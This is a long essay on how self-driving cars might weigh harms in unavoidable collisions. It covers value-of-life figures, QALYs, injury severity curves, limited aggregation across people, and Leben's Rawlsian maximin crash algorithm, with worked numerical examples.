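The department uses the same value regardless of a person's age, income or mode of travel. Researchers have estimated separate values by sex, race, age and immigration status, but the department says it ignores these differences because transport rules affect a broad cross-section of people, and for "other policy reasons" that it doesn't specify. When a project mainly affects infants, disabled passengers or the elderly, analysts still use the same value but tell decision-makers which group is affected.

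Equal treatment is therefore the department's decision and does not follow from the wage data. Values based strictly on willingness to pay would be higher for the rich, who can afford to spend more on safety. One study the department cites found that a 1% difference in workers' incomes was associated with a 1.44% difference in the value of a statistical life. If that held at all income levels, someone with half another person's income would have a value 37% as high. Suppose both pedestrians in the two-option example earn half as much as the passenger. Counting each at 0.37 reduces the weighted harm of going straight from 0.60 to 0.22, and the car now drives into them because they are poorer.

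The main objection to treating willingness to pay as a moral weight is that being richer doesn't give anyone a stronger reason to be spared. What people would spend on their own safety is good evidence of whether they would want a tax-funded crash barrier, since they would pay for it and benefit from it. In a collision between strangers, however, the pedestrian isn't buying anything from the passenger. Using one average figure for everyone avoids the worst of the wealth problem, but that figure no longer reflects each person's own preferences. It also applies the choices of people with paid jobs to children and pensioners, who were not in the wage studies.

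The estimates are also hard to apply to a crash because they concern tiny risks. The department assumes that people would pay twice as much to avoid twice the risk, and says this stops being appropriate when the payment becomes a substantial part of a person's income. A passenger facing a 50% chance of death is far outside that range. A manufacturer could answer that it chooses the program long before any crash, when the choice adds very little to each road user's risk. That seems a reasonable defense of using the figure to set a general policy, but it requires judging the program as a whole rather than the emergency in which someone is about to be hit.

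Because of uncertainty, the department asks analysts to repeat their calculations with a low value of $5.4 million and a high value of $13.4 million, around a central value of $9.6 million, in 2015 dollars. By contrast, Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026) reports that the Environmental Protection Agency will stop putting a dollar value on lives saved when it sets rules for two air pollutants, because it considers its earlier estimates too uncertain. Unless officials consider those lives separately, leaving them out of the sum has the same effect as valuing them at zero.

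### Counting years instead of lives

A designer could also measure a death by the years of life lost. Suppose a car must hit either a 25-year-old with 55 years left or two 75-year-olds with 12 years left each. A car that minimizes deaths would hit the 25-year-old, but one that minimizes lost life-years would hit the older pair, who would lose 24 years between them. It would spare the 75-year-olds only if there were at least five of them.

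Economists often discount future years of life, counting them for less the further away they are. At a rate of 4% a year, the 25-year-old's remaining life counts as about 22.1 years and each older person's as about 9.4. The car still hits the two older people, but if there were three, it would hit the 25-year-old instead. The discount rate, a technical setting that most people would never think to question, therefore affects how much age counts.

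Quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) weight each year of life by the person's health, where 1 means perfect health and 0 means a state no better than death. This lets an analyst compare a fatal injury with one that leaves someone in pain for decades. It also gives less weight to saving the life of someone who is already disabled. If a wheelchair user's years are rated 0.8 each, 40 of them count as 32, so a car that minimizes lost QALYs would hit the wheelchair user to spare someone of the same age who can walk.

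The transport department's fractions come from QALYs too, because researchers had no good estimates of what people would pay to avoid each level of injury. Each fraction is the share of an average victim's remaining quality-adjusted life that the injury takes away, which is about a tenth for a serious injury. The department multiplies that tenth by the same dollar value for everyone, so a serious injury to a 20-year-old counts as much as one to a 70-year-old, even though a tenth of the younger person's remaining life is many more years. The department uses QALYs to compare injuries but not people, and a designer who wants to treat road users equally can do the same.

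### How steep the curve should be

Engineers have also invented their own severity curves. In *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making*, James Pickering and Keith Burnham simulated a braking car that must hit either a rigid barrier, injuring the people inside, or a group of pedestrians. They predicted the occupants' injuries from how far the front of the car would crumple, and the pedestrians' injuries from the speed of impact. They put both predictions on a scale from 1 to 5 and gave level n a harm score of (n!)², the square of 1 × 2 × … × n. The five scores are 1, 4, 36, 576 and 14,400. An injury between two levels gets a weighted average of their scores. The program then multiplies the score by the number of people.

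In the main example, a car with two occupants brakes from 20 meters a second to 17.3 before impact. Hitting the barrier would put each occupant about 71% of the way from level 3 to level 4. Hitting the pedestrians would put each pedestrian about 37% of the way. The published total is lower for the barrier (390.2) than for two pedestrians (476.4), so the car hits the barrier.

The first total is wrong because it matches each share with the wrong level, and this mistake reverses the result. The formula actually gives 0.2946 × 36 + 0.7054 × 576 = 416.9 for each occupant, or 833.8 for both. With the correct total, the car should steer into the two pedestrians, or even three (714.7), and choose the barrier only if there are four (952.9).

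The steepness of the curve partly explains this result. If the program added up the levels instead, the two occupants would score 7.4 together and each pedestrian 3.4, so the car would hit two pedestrians but not three. Under the factorial curve, a difference of a third of a level makes each occupant's score 75% higher than a pedestrian's, which is enough for the car to hit three pedestrians.

The table shows, for each of four curves, how many lesser injuries equal one injury at level 5. Pickering and Burnham's levels are not MAIS levels, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

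| Lesser injury | Ranks | Squared ranks | Transport department | (n!)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 4 | 1.25 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 25 |
| Level 3 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 400 |
| Level 2 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 12.6 | 3,600 |
| Level 1 | 5 | 25 | 198 | 14,400 |

If a car must injure either one person at level 5 or five people at level 3, the two curves on the left favor sparing the five, and the two on the right favor sparing the one. With six people at level 3, the transport department's fractions also favor sparing the group, but the factorial curve would do so only with more than 400. Pickering and Burnham chose such a steep curve so that the car would avoid severe collisions. That aim is understandable, but they give no medical or moral evidence for 400 over, say, 40. The Munich planner, described in a later section, uses a harm curve fitted to accident data.

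### Harm compared with a default

The scales so far measure how badly an injury leaves a person. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, define harm differently, as a loss that an action causes compared with what the person could reasonably expect. Let u be the utility of the actual outcome, u′ the utility of the outcome another action would have brought about, and d the default utility. If choosing the first action instead of the other caused the actual outcome, the harm is:

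harm = max(0, min(d, u′) − u)

When there are several alternatives, the harm is the largest value this formula gives, or zero if there is no causation. The formula takes a minimum because nobody should be blamed for failing to do the impossible. Beckers and colleagues imagine a customer who would normally tip $20 but has only $5 and gives all of it. The waiter gets less than the default but isn't harmed, because the customer had no better option.

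Minimizing harm in this sense can conflict with maximizing expected utility. In their example, a patient can stay on a medicine that keeps an illness stable, with a utility of 0.5, or have an operation that either restores full health (1) or causes death (0). If the risk of death is 10%, the operation has an expected utility of 0.9 and the medicine only 0.5. But if the patient has taken the medicine for years and 0.5 is the default, the medicine does no harm, while the operation has an expected harm of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Minimizing harm then means staying on the medicine.

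The answer depends on the default, d. If d is higher than 0.5, the medicine also does harm whenever the operation would have succeeded, and the expected harm is 0.9 × (d − 0.5). This exceeds 0.05 once d is above about 0.56, and the operation becomes the less harmful choice. A patient who regards even slightly better health as normal should therefore have the operation.

Richens, Beard and Thompson instead use a default action, such as giving no treatment. Beckers and colleagues object that a doctor who treats nobody would then harm nobody. Similarly, a car whose default action was to hold its lane would count as harming nobody by doing so, however many pedestrians were in front of it. If the default is full health for everyone, the totals in the two-option example stay at 0.60 and 0.50.

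Beckers and colleagues don't think such totals are always enough, because a policy may place too much of the harm on one group. They suggest listing the groups to protect and adding a fixed penalty if any group's average harm exceeds the overall average by more than a set amount. Going straight gives the pedestrians an average of 0.30, 0.10 above the average for all three people. Swerving gives the passenger 0.50, 0.33 above the average. If the permitted excess is 0.20, only swerving incurs the penalty, and any penalty larger than 0.10 makes the car go straight.

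## One broken arm against a thousand damaged cars: limits on adding small harms

If we assign every harm a number and add the numbers up, enough small harms can outweigh any large one. Kauppinen, in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, describes a case where this seems wrong. A driver must choose between a risk of permanently damaging a cyclist's arm and an equal risk of causing a rockslide that would wreck a thousand parked cars without hurting anyone. Kauppinen thinks the driver should risk the rockslide.

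Adding up the harms gives the opposite answer. Suppose each car is worth $20,000 and the broken arm counts as a serious injury, which the US Department of Transportation values at $1,491,000. Then 75 cars outweigh the arm, and a thousand outweigh it 13 times over. A designer could put a higher price on the arm, but that only raises the number of cars needed. At $30 million, 1,501 cars would outweigh it. A designer who holds that no number of cars is enough has to stop adding harms, at least in cases like this one.

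### For and against adding

Philosophers usually discuss the problem with headaches and deaths. Norcross's *Comparing Harms* defends full aggregation, the view that enough headaches can outweigh a human life. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare set out the argument as a chain. For any number of deaths, some larger number of severe mutilations is worse. For any number of those mutilations, some much larger number of slightly less severe harms is worse, and so on down to sprained ankles and finally headaches. If "worse than" is transitive (A is worse than C whenever A is worse than B and B is worse than C), then enough headaches are worse than the deaths. Anyone who rejects this conclusion must deny one of these steps or give up transitivity. Both are hard, the first because the harms compared at each step are so alike.

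At the other extreme, Taurek (1977), in *Should the numbers count?*, denies that suffering adds up across people. He argues that many people's minor headaches don't add up to anyone having a migraine. He also asks for whom it is worse if five people die instead of one, since each of the five loses only his or her own life. If he had to choose between saving five people and saving one, he would toss a coin to give all six the same chance. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* defends a milder position, on which a coin toss may be right between groups of 1,000,000 and 1,000,001, because its fairness can outweigh one extra life, but not between groups of very different sizes.

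*Innumerate Ethics* (Parfit, 1978) restates another of Taurek's arguments. Suppose we can save either one stranger's life or another stranger's arm. If the choice belonged to the owner of the arm, he could permissibly save his arm. Taurek holds that what we ought to do must be the same as what the owner ought to do, so we are not obliged to save the life. Parfit questions this premise by asking what difference between us and the owner might matter. An obvious one is that the arm is his, and people may give their own bodies some priority. That priority doesn't apply to a bystander or an empty self-driving car, although a car that acts on behalf of its passenger is harder to classify. Parfit argues that numbers matter because each person counts equally, so more people count for more.

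A less radical way to avoid adding is always to satisfy the strongest individual claim, where a claim is a person's moral reason to be spared a harm. This protects the cyclist's arm, but it also means saving one person from death rather than any number of people from paralysis, which most people find too extreme. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon tried to find a middle position. In his best-known example, Jones has had an accident in a television station's transmitter room and is in severe pain. Rescuing him now would interrupt a World Cup match for hundreds of millions of viewers, while waiting would leave him in pain until the match ends. Scanlon holds that we must rescue him now, however many people are watching.

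Scanlon is a contractualist, so he tests a moral principle by asking whether any individual could reasonably reject it. He therefore compares one person's complaint with another's, and no viewer's complaint is nearly as strong as Jones's. Yet Scanlon also says that the number of people harmed may count when the lesser harm is serious enough to be "relevant" to the greater one. Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, notes that this is hard to fit into a theory in which only individuals can complain.

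### Which claims count

Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, turns the idea into a rule called Aggregate Relevant Claims. A person's claim to help is stronger the more they stand to gain from it and the worse off they would be without it. A claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. One should then add up the strength of the claims that count and choose the option that satisfies the greatest total.

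Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, determines which claims are strong enough to count by asking how far people may favor themselves. Someone about to become paraplegic may spend their own money on their own cure instead of a stranger's life-saving treatment, but someone about to get a headache may not. Claims to avoid paraplegia therefore count against a death, and claims to avoid headaches don't. Voorhoeve starts from the same permission as Taurek's argument about the arm, but uses it only to decide whether the weaker claim counts.

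Lazar's *Limited Aggregation and Risk* uses a similar test and explains why a claim that fails it still doesn't count when many people share it. If you would have a duty to put up with a headache to save a stranger's life, you can't complain when someone else saves the stranger and leaves you with the headache. Neither can anyone else who is left with a headache, so there are no complaints to add up.

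Voorhoeve reports an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list. About 64% would save a large enough group from paraplegia rather than one person from death, but would save the one person over any number of people with headaches. Another 31% would always save the life, and only 4% would choose the larger group in both cases if it were large enough. Voorhoeve acknowledges that the sample is unrepresentative, but the survey still shows that limited aggregation has support well beyond the few philosophers who have defended it in print.

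In 1990, Oregon officials ranked treatments by cost-effectiveness for the state's Medicaid program, which provides health care for the poor, and put capping teeth ahead of treating life-threatening appendicitis. The public was outraged. Voorhoeve takes the outrage as support for limited aggregation, while the philosopher Daniel Hausman attributes it to compassion for the people who would die. The outrage does count against simply adding up harms, but it doesn't favor limited aggregation over always satisfying the strongest claim, since someone who does the latter would have been just as outraged.

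Kauppinen draws on Voorhoeve for a rule called Minimize Relevant Harms, which requires a driver or car to minimize the sum of morally relevant expected harms. A harm is relevant only if it gives someone a strong enough claim compared with the claims on the other side. Kauppinen leaves this comparison to judgment and limits the rule to cases where nobody affected is responsible for the danger.

### One person, twenty people or a thousand

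A program needs an explicit rule for when a harm is too small to count against another. Suppose its designer decides that a harm counts only if it is at least a tenth as bad as the other. At the prices above, losing a car is about a seventy-fifth as bad as the damage to the cyclist's arm, so the cars don't count. In the two-option example, each pedestrian's injury is 0.6 as bad as the passenger's, so the pedestrians' claims count and the car still swerves. The car would go straight only if the threshold were above 0.6.

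A small change in the threshold can determine whether serious injuries can ever outweigh a death. On the US scale, a serious injury is 0.105 times as bad as a death, so ten serious injuries outweigh a death if the threshold is 0.10, but no number of them does if it is 0.11.

A worse problem appears with three groups. Suppose a rescue robot can reach only one group in time. The first is one person facing a harm of 1, the second is twenty people facing 0.2 each, and the third is a thousand people facing 0.03 each.

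| Choice | Smaller harm as a share of the larger | Does it count? | Totals | Whom to rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one or the twenty | 20% | Yes | 1 against 4 | The twenty |
| The twenty or the thousand | 15% | Yes | 4 against 30 | The thousand |
| The one or the thousand | 3% | No | 1 against 0 | The one |

The robot should protect the twenty over the one, the thousand over the twenty, and the one over the thousand. Whichever group it protects, it should have protected another. This is Norcross's chain with only two steps. The designer has accepted both steps but rejected the conclusion that the robot should protect the thousand over the one.

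The cycle occurs at any threshold above 0.03 and up to 0.15. At 0.03 or below, every harm counts and the thousand win. Between 0.15 and 0.2, the thousand no longer count against the twenty, so the twenty win. Above 0.2, the one wins. But a designer can't avoid cycles by picking a different threshold, because other groups with other injuries would produce a cycle at that threshold too.

Voorhoeve's rule avoids the cycle by comparing every claim with the strongest competing claim. When all three groups are present, the strongest claim belongs to the person facing a harm of 1. The thousand people's claims are too weak by comparison to count, so the robot rescues the twenty, whose harms total 4, rather than the one. If the one person can't be reached, the strongest remaining claim is 0.2. The claims of the thousand then count again, and the robot should rescue them instead of the twenty.

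So whether the robot helps the twenty or the thousand depends on someone it will not help in either case. The philosopher John Halstead objects that the rule implies its followers should even pay to find out whether that person can be saved. In a machine, one false sensor reading could switch help from one group to the other, even if the machine had detected both groups correctly.

In reply, Voorhoeve describes someone with a spare room who would prefer to live alone. Taking in an asylum seeker would be generous but not required. Then an old friend asks to stay, and the owner once promised to return a similar favor. Living alone would now break the promise, but giving the room to the asylum seeker instead would be permissible. The promise rules out living alone even if the owner never hosts the friend. Similarly, the gravest claim can rule out rescuing the thousand even if nobody satisfies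 that claim, because passing someone over to prevent such minor harms would be disrespectful.

The example shows that this kind of dependence can be reasonable. It is less clear that the example should reassure the thousand, who lose their rescue because of a claim that nobody satisfies. Privitera (2017) argues in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?* that Voorhoeve's rule requires a cyclic pattern of choice and that his defense of it fails. Lazar avoids some of these reversals by allowing a group's combined interests to disqualify a small one. If a life clearly outweighs a finger, and many people's legs together outweigh that life, then the legs clearly outweigh the finger even when no life is at stake. He accepts that the order of two options can still reverse in other cases.

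The same dependence affects a car that must hit one of the three groups, but the outcome differs because the other two groups escape. Under Minimize Relevant Harms, with each harm measured against the gravest one present, hitting the one counts as 1 unit of harm, hitting the twenty as 4, and hitting the thousand as 0, so the car injures the thousand. If the path toward the one is blocked, the thousand's injuries count again and the car hits the twenty. A designer therefore can't assume that a rule for rescues will favor the same group in a collision.

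### Groups with mixed injuries

In real cases, people in the same group rarely have identical injuries, and Tomlin shows that this makes the phrase "strongest competing claim" ambiguous. It could mean the strongest claim anywhere in the situation or the strongest claim in the other group. He argues that both readings are seriously flawed.

Suppose a lifeboat crew can save either a hundred people from a harm of 0.03 each or ten people from a harm of 0.2 each. The smaller harms count, so the totals are 3 and 2, and the crew should save the hundred. Now suppose a dying person, who faces a harm of 1, is with the hundred. If a harm counts only when it is large enough relative to the largest harm anyone faces, the harms of 0.03 no longer count, but those of 0.2 still do. The larger group's total falls to 1, so the crew should now save the ten, which means that adding a dying person to the larger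 group has made it less worth saving.

Comparing claims only with those in the other group solves this case but causes a problem in others. Suppose a robot can save either one person from a harm of 1 or six people from harms of 0.17 each. The totals are 1 and 1.02, so it should save the six. Now add one person facing a harm of 0.03 to the first group and a billion people facing the same harm to the second. The harm to the person added to the first group counts because it is more than a tenth of 0.17, but the harms to the billion don't count because each is less than a tenth of 1. The totals are now 1.03 and 1.02, so the robot should save the two people in the first group rather than the billion and six in the second.

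Tomlin considers more complicated readings and suspects that none will work. A rule with several standards of comparison treats equal claims unequally, while one with a single standard can make an extra claim count against its own group. One possible solution, which Van Gils calls Sequential Claims-Matching, is to match claims against one another in stages instead of testing them all against one standard.

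The order of matching matters, as a dilemma from the philosopher Joe Horton shows. Hart's *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* restates it with two hospital wards. Ward A has one dying patient, and ward B has a thousand patients who will each lose a finger. Fingers don't count against a life, so ward A gets the resources. Then a hundred patients facing paraplegia arrive in ward A, and five facing the loss of a limb arrive in ward B. In Hart's example, four limbs are as bad as one death, and four fingers are as bad as one case of paraplegia. If the hospital first matches the limbs against the death, and then the fingers against the cases of paraplegia, ward B has the greater harm in both comparisons. The resources therefore go to ward B, even though ward A received more of the new patients and their conditions are worse.

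Hart agrees that this result would refute limited aggregation, but limited aggregationists can avoid it by rejecting that way of matching the harms. They still face the other half of the dilemma. When the harms are matched as above, ward B wins both comparisons. But if the hospital compares the death with the fingers and the paraplegia with the limbs, ward A wins both. Whatever the hospital decides about the full wards, its decision will conflict with both separate verdicts under one of these matchings.

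Hart answers that winning each comparison separately doesn't guarantee winning overall. A football team can have the better player in every position and still lose to a team that plays well together. In the wards, a death affects whether the lost fingers count at all. This makes the result understandable, but it also makes planning harder for engineers, because a planner could not compare road users two at a time and combine the results. It would have to evaluate the entire scene at once. Philosophers are still working on the view, and Mann (2026) defends it against prominent objections in a thesis.

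### Small risks to many people

The harms in these examples are certain, but a car's choices mostly involve risks. In *Great harms from small benefits grow*, Norcross (1998) uses risk to argue for full aggregation from two ordinary judgments. The first is that one person dying is better than five million people each facing a one-in-a-million risk of death. The second is that five million people each facing that risk is better than each of them having a moderate headache for a day. By transitivity, one person dying is better than five million people having such headaches.

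The two judgments are based on different views of the same risk. The first is based on the whole group, in which about five people will die. The second is plausible because each person, considering only his or her own prospects, might well accept such a tiny risk to avoid a day's headache. A limited aggregationist has to decide which view determines the strength of a claim.

Suppose a million people each face a one-in-a-million chance of death. If death counts as a loss of 1, each person's claim before the event is worth only 0.000001, but anyone who dies loses the full 1. The expected number of deaths is one, but if the risks are independent, the chance that anyone dies is only about 63%. With five million people, it is over 99%.

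On the before-the-event reading, with a threshold of a tenth, a robot should save one person from a harm of 0.03 that is certain to happen rather than remove a one-in-a-million risk of death from each of a million people. Each person's risk is only a thirty-thousandth as large as that harm, so none of the risks count. The answer is the same for a billion people, even though about a thousand of them would die. Lazar rejects the reading because of cases like this.

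Fried's *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* discusses an example from Sophia Reibetanz that shows how arbitrary the reading can be. A hundred laborers are working in a field with an unexploded mine that will seriously injure one of them. A passerby can disarm it, but will certainly catch pneumonia, which is a tenth as bad as the injury. Each laborer's expected harm is therefore a tenth of the passerby's. If claims compete only one against one, the passerby may leave the mine. With the one-tenth threshold, each laborer's claim is just large enough to count, and together the claims easily outweigh the passerby's. But if one more laborer joins them, each laborer's expected harm falls slightly below the threshold, and the passerby may leave the mine even though it will still injure one person.

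The after-the-event reading compares the harms people would actually suffer. It handles the mine case well, but if any chance of death gives someone the full claim of a dying person, it forbids almost everything. It would forbid driving to a shop for popcorn, because the trip might kill someone and nobody's wish for popcorn counts against a life. Fried borrows the term "moral gridlock" for this result.

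Lazar shows that we can't avoid both problems by building the threshold into the value of each outcome and then maximizing expected value, as many planners do. In Lazar's example, Xavier has a 99% chance of a fatal illness, and there is an independent 10% chance that a billion other people will have headaches. Saving Xavier is worth 1,000,000, and curing a headache is worth 1, or nothing if Xavier is also ill. Treating Xavier has an expected value of 990,000 (Lazar's table has 999,000, but the ranking is the same). Treating the others has an expected value of 1,000,000, because there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that they have headaches and Xavier is well. Treating the headaches therefore ranks higher because of an outcome that almost certainly won't happen. With enough people, it would rank higher however close to certain Xavier's illness was.

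Lazar also works out a milder after-the-event rule, which discounts a possible death by its probability when determining what others would have to give up to prevent it. If Xavier's risk is one in 100,000, nobody has to accept a headache to remove it, so the headaches count, and enough of them can outweigh the risk. But suppose someone decides in advance on 100,000 such choices, each with a different person at risk. The series can be expected to cause one death, and people would have to accept headaches to prevent that, so the rule forbids the series even though it permits each choice on its own.

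Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, argues that no partly aggregative view can be adequate, using cases that combine risk with several decisions. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replies that the same conflict arises without risk. In Wu's view, the conflict comes from principles about how choices at different times must fit together, and limited aggregationists have independent reasons to reject those principles. This protects the theory from the charge of incoherence, but someone who has to approve the whole series of choices in advance still has to decide whether to do so.

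### Can contractualism avoid adding?

Fried argues that contractualists have no good solution to this problem. If people choose a principle before they know how it will affect them, most will prefer the one with the best expected results for themselves. When risks and benefits are evenly spread, this is roughly the principle with the best total, so contractualists end up adding harms and benefits across people after all. If people may instead object based on what actually happens to them, whoever would suffer the worst injury can veto almost any useful activity.

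Many contractualists combine the two by giving full weight to harms that are certain to occur and discounting uncertain ones. Scanlon, for example, would stop the broadcast to rescue Jones but would let a company build new transmission towers with adequate precautions, even though some workers will probably be hurt as badly as he is. Fried replies that no harm is completely certain in advance, and that how certain it looks depends on how one describes the action. A vaccine that kills one person in a million poses a tiny risk to each patient, but giving it to ten million people will kill about ten. Both descriptions fit the same vaccinations, so the choice of description can't determine whether the vaccinations are permissible.

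Fried suggests that people react more strongly to an identified victim mainly for psychological reasons. That may not fully explain Jones's case, since he would have a strong claim even if nobody knew his name. But her argument shows that a rule can't depend on whether its author happens to consider one patient or ten million.

Lazar prefers a hybrid view, which compares the risk that one person faces beforehand with the harms that others would actually suffer, and asks how much risk that person could have a duty to bear to prevent them. Nobody has to accept a 90% risk of death to spare any number of people a headache. But someone might have to accept a small risk to prevent a hundred expected deaths, whether these come from a high risk to a few people or a low risk to many. Lazar's final version also aims to permit long series of small risks for minor benefits. The hybrid gives more sensible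 answers than either reading alone, but a programmer would still have to put numbers on how much risk people can have a duty to bear.

### One rule for a whole fleet

A human driver decides about one trip at a time, while a manufacturer decides in advance about millions. The philosopher Thoma illustrates the difference with an automated rescue center that can either save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. Thoma thinks the certain rescue is a reasonable choice for a single decision. But if a designer must set one policy for a hundred independent cases, always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people, while always taking the risk saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100.

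Thoma's example shows that a designer can't assume that a good rule for one case is also a good rule for a fleet. It doesn't show that minor harms can outweigh grave ones, because everyone in the example faces death.

Suppose a setting lets cars pass cyclists slightly closer, which saves the passenger 30 seconds a trip and adds a one-in-100-million chance of killing a cyclist. At the US rates described earlier, where one death equals about 628,000 hours of travel, the added risk is equivalent to about 23 seconds, so the setting is worth having if judged by expected harm on a single trip. If a million cars each make a thousand trips a year, the setting saves about 8.3 million hours and kills about ten cyclists, whose deaths equal 6.3 million hours, so the total still favors it. But the totals combine small benefits to many people. If the designer instead compares what each person actually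 stands to lose over the year, the choice is between about eight hours for each car's user and death for about ten cyclists. Losing eight hours is nowhere near a tenth as bad as dying, so on this view the time savings don't count and the designer should reject the setting.

A defender of the setting could say that each trip is permissible, and that a series of permissible acts is permissible too. Lazar mentions this defense but finds it a stretch. It is particularly weak for a manufacturer, which approves the whole series when it releases the software. The setting is easier to defend if the people at risk also benefit. Most people might accept a tiny extra risk as cyclists in return for faster trips as passengers, but someone who cycles everywhere and never uses such a car gets only the risk. Fried accepts that unevenly spread risks can justify departing from a plain sum. She thinks such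 cases are uncommon, but they may be fairly common on roads that cars share with cyclists and pedestrians.

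## Leben's collision algorithm: protecting whoever is worst off

Limited aggregation keeps small harms from outweighing grave ones, but it still adds up the harms that count. Maximin, short for "maximize the minimum", involves no adding, because only the worst-off person's position matters. Its best-known justification comes from the American philosopher John Rawls, who asked in 1971 what rules people would accept if they had to choose without knowing who they were. In this imagined situation, which Rawls called the original position, a "veil of ignorance" hides everything that distinguishes them, such as age, ethnicity, religion and career. They still know what human beings in general need, and each wants to do as well as possible. Rawls argued that because any of them could turn out to be the worst-off member of society, they would choose the rules that make that position as good as it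 can be.

Rawls was thinking of political and economic institutions. The philosopher Derek Leben applied the rule to car crashes in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017). His algorithm has four steps:

1. Estimate each person's probability of survival under each action.
2. Find the lowest probability under each action.
3. Choose the action whose lowest probability is highest.
4. If actions tie, set the tied values aside and compare the next lowest. If nothing is left to compare, choose at random.

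Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017), a blog post about the paper, gives an example with one passenger and four pedestrians. If the car brakes in its lane, it hits the pedestrians, and each has a 5% chance of survival while the passenger has a 99% chance. If it swerves into a wall, the passenger has a 1% chance and each pedestrian has a 99% chance. The worst-off person has a better chance if the car brakes (5%) than if it swerves (1%), so the car brakes, even though braking leads to 3.81 expected deaths and swerving to 1.03. If the pedestrians had the 1% chance and the passenger the 5%, the car would swerve.

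Because the two-option example uses expected harm instead of survival, maximin means choosing the action whose largest individual harm is smallest. The worst-off person bears 0.30 if the car goes straight and 0.50 if it swerves, so the car should go straight under maximin, although it should swerve to minimize the sum of harms. Adding more pedestrians at 0.30 each, even a hundred, wouldn't change the maximin choice. The passenger's switching weight falls from 1.2 under the sum to 0.6 under maximin, so the car would swerve only if a designer gave the passenger's harm less than 0.6 times the weight of a pedestrian's.

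### When numbers count

Suppose a car must hit either one person or five, and whoever it hits has the same slim chance of survival. Leben's original algorithm set aside all these tied survival chances at once. That left only the people the car would miss, who were equally safe under both actions, so the car chose at random.

In *Ethics for Robots* (2019), Leben gives up this version because it can treat two actions as equal even when one is better for someone and worse for nobody. If one action gives three people 1, 2 and 2 units of some good and another gives them 1, 1 and 2, the first is better for the second person and the same for the others. But setting aside every 1 leaves only 2s on both sides, so the algorithm rates the actions as equal. Leben now sets aside one tied value at a time, a rule known as leximin. After removing a single 1 from each side, the algorithm compares 2 with 1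 and chooses the first action. In the collision, the car now spares the five. Keeling had pointed out in 2018 that leximin, given complete information, favors the larger group in such cases.

With this tie-break, the number of people matters only when the chances of survival are exactly equal. If the one person would have a 4.9% chance of surviving being hit and each of the five a 5.0% chance, the car hits the five. Estimates based on speed, angle and body size will almost never be exactly equal, so the tie-break will rarely apply. A programmer could round every estimate to the nearest 5%, which would make 4.9% and 5.0% equal. But 7.4% would then become 5% and 7.6% would become 10%, so a difference of 0.2 percentage points could still decide whether the car hits the five.

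Leben also sketches how a planner might use the rule. The car moves through its surroundings like a marble on a landscape, drawn toward its destination and pushed away from raised areas. The height of each area is the probability of death for the worst-off person in a collision there. This is simple to compute, but it leaves out the rule's tie-break. An area where a collision would give five people a 30% risk of death is as high as one where it would give a single person that risk.

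### Worst off from what starting point?

Leben's book also changes the rule to rank people by how much an action would change their situation, instead of by where they end up. In one example, a healthy person has 90 units of health and five others have 5 each. One action would put everybody at 30, and a second would give the healthy person 99 and the others 10. The first action is better when judged by final health, because its minimum is 30 instead of 10. The second is better when judged by changes, because everyone gains at least 5 units, while the first action takes 60 from the healthy person. Leben chooses the second action, although the first creates more health overall, with a net gain of 65 units against 34 (the book gives 16, but the ranking is the same).

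Measuring changes helps with a problem that Keeling raises for any theory that considers only harm. Most people think Foot's trolley driver may steer toward one workman to save five, but they don't think a surgeon may kill one patient and use the organs to save five others. Leximin permits both killings if it compares only who ends up dead, because the two cases are then alike. Comparing changes instead rules out the surgery, because the patient killed would lose almost everything, while the other five are already close to death and have little to lose. The trolley driver may still steer toward the one workman, because all six workmen were healthy to begin with.

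That answer depends on which moment is used as the baseline for comparison. Just after the brakes fail, the five workmen are already almost certain to die. If that is the baseline, doing nothing makes nobody worse off, and the driver should let the trolley run. A car's designer would also have to choose a baseline, and the theory gives little guidance on which to pick.

### One percentage point against fifteen lives

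The most serious problem with maximin is that it can require large losses for others in exchange for a tiny improvement for whoever is worst off. Suppose a car has two options that affect 21 people.

| Action | One person's chance of survival | Each of twenty others' chance | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10% | 90% | 2.9 |
| Y | 11% | 12% | 18.5 |

The lowest chance of survival is 10% under X and 11% under Y, so maximin picks Y. The worst-off person gains one percentage point, and the others together lose the equivalent of 15.6 lives. A weighted sum would favor Y only if it gave the worst-off person a weight above 1,560.

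In his 2017 paper, Leben anticipates the complaint that maximin can let more people die. According to Philosophical Disquisitions, he replies that any moral rule gives counterintuitive results if followed consistently, and that the results seem less strange to someone who takes the veil of ignorance seriously. The first reply would excuse almost any rule. The second is better, but it depends on whether people behind the veil would choose maximin. Leben also predicts that, over millions of journeys, adding up risks would lead to fewer collisions, while his own rule might lead to fewer fatal ones. The choice between X and Y shows that his rule can't reduce fatal collisions in every case. A later section describes a planner with a maximin term that researchers have tested in simulation.

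In his 2018 critique, Keeling concludes that we have reason to reject the algorithm. Rawls had the people in the original position choose between distributions of primary goods, the things everybody needs whatever their aims. Keeling grants that survival is such a good, but one of his objections is that a probability of survival may not be. If it isn't, people choosing between X and Y are choosing between gambles, since someone with an 11% chance of survival will either live or die. In his book, Leben describes the probability of survival as a stand-in for health, and he says he is willing to revise the scale. A better scale of injury would make the measurements more accurate, but the choice would still be between gambles.

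Another objection is that maximin rewards carelessness. Like the harm-minimizing car in Goodall's thought experiment, Leben's car would hit a motorcyclist wearing a helmet rather than one without. Leben replies that nobody would stop wearing a helmet for this reason, since ordinary crashes are far more common than dilemmas. That seems right. He also denies that the car targets or punishes anyone, because it is programmed only to raise the lowest chance of survival. This is a less convincing answer to the charge of unfairness, since the car still hits the rider who took the precaution.

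### What people would choose behind the veil

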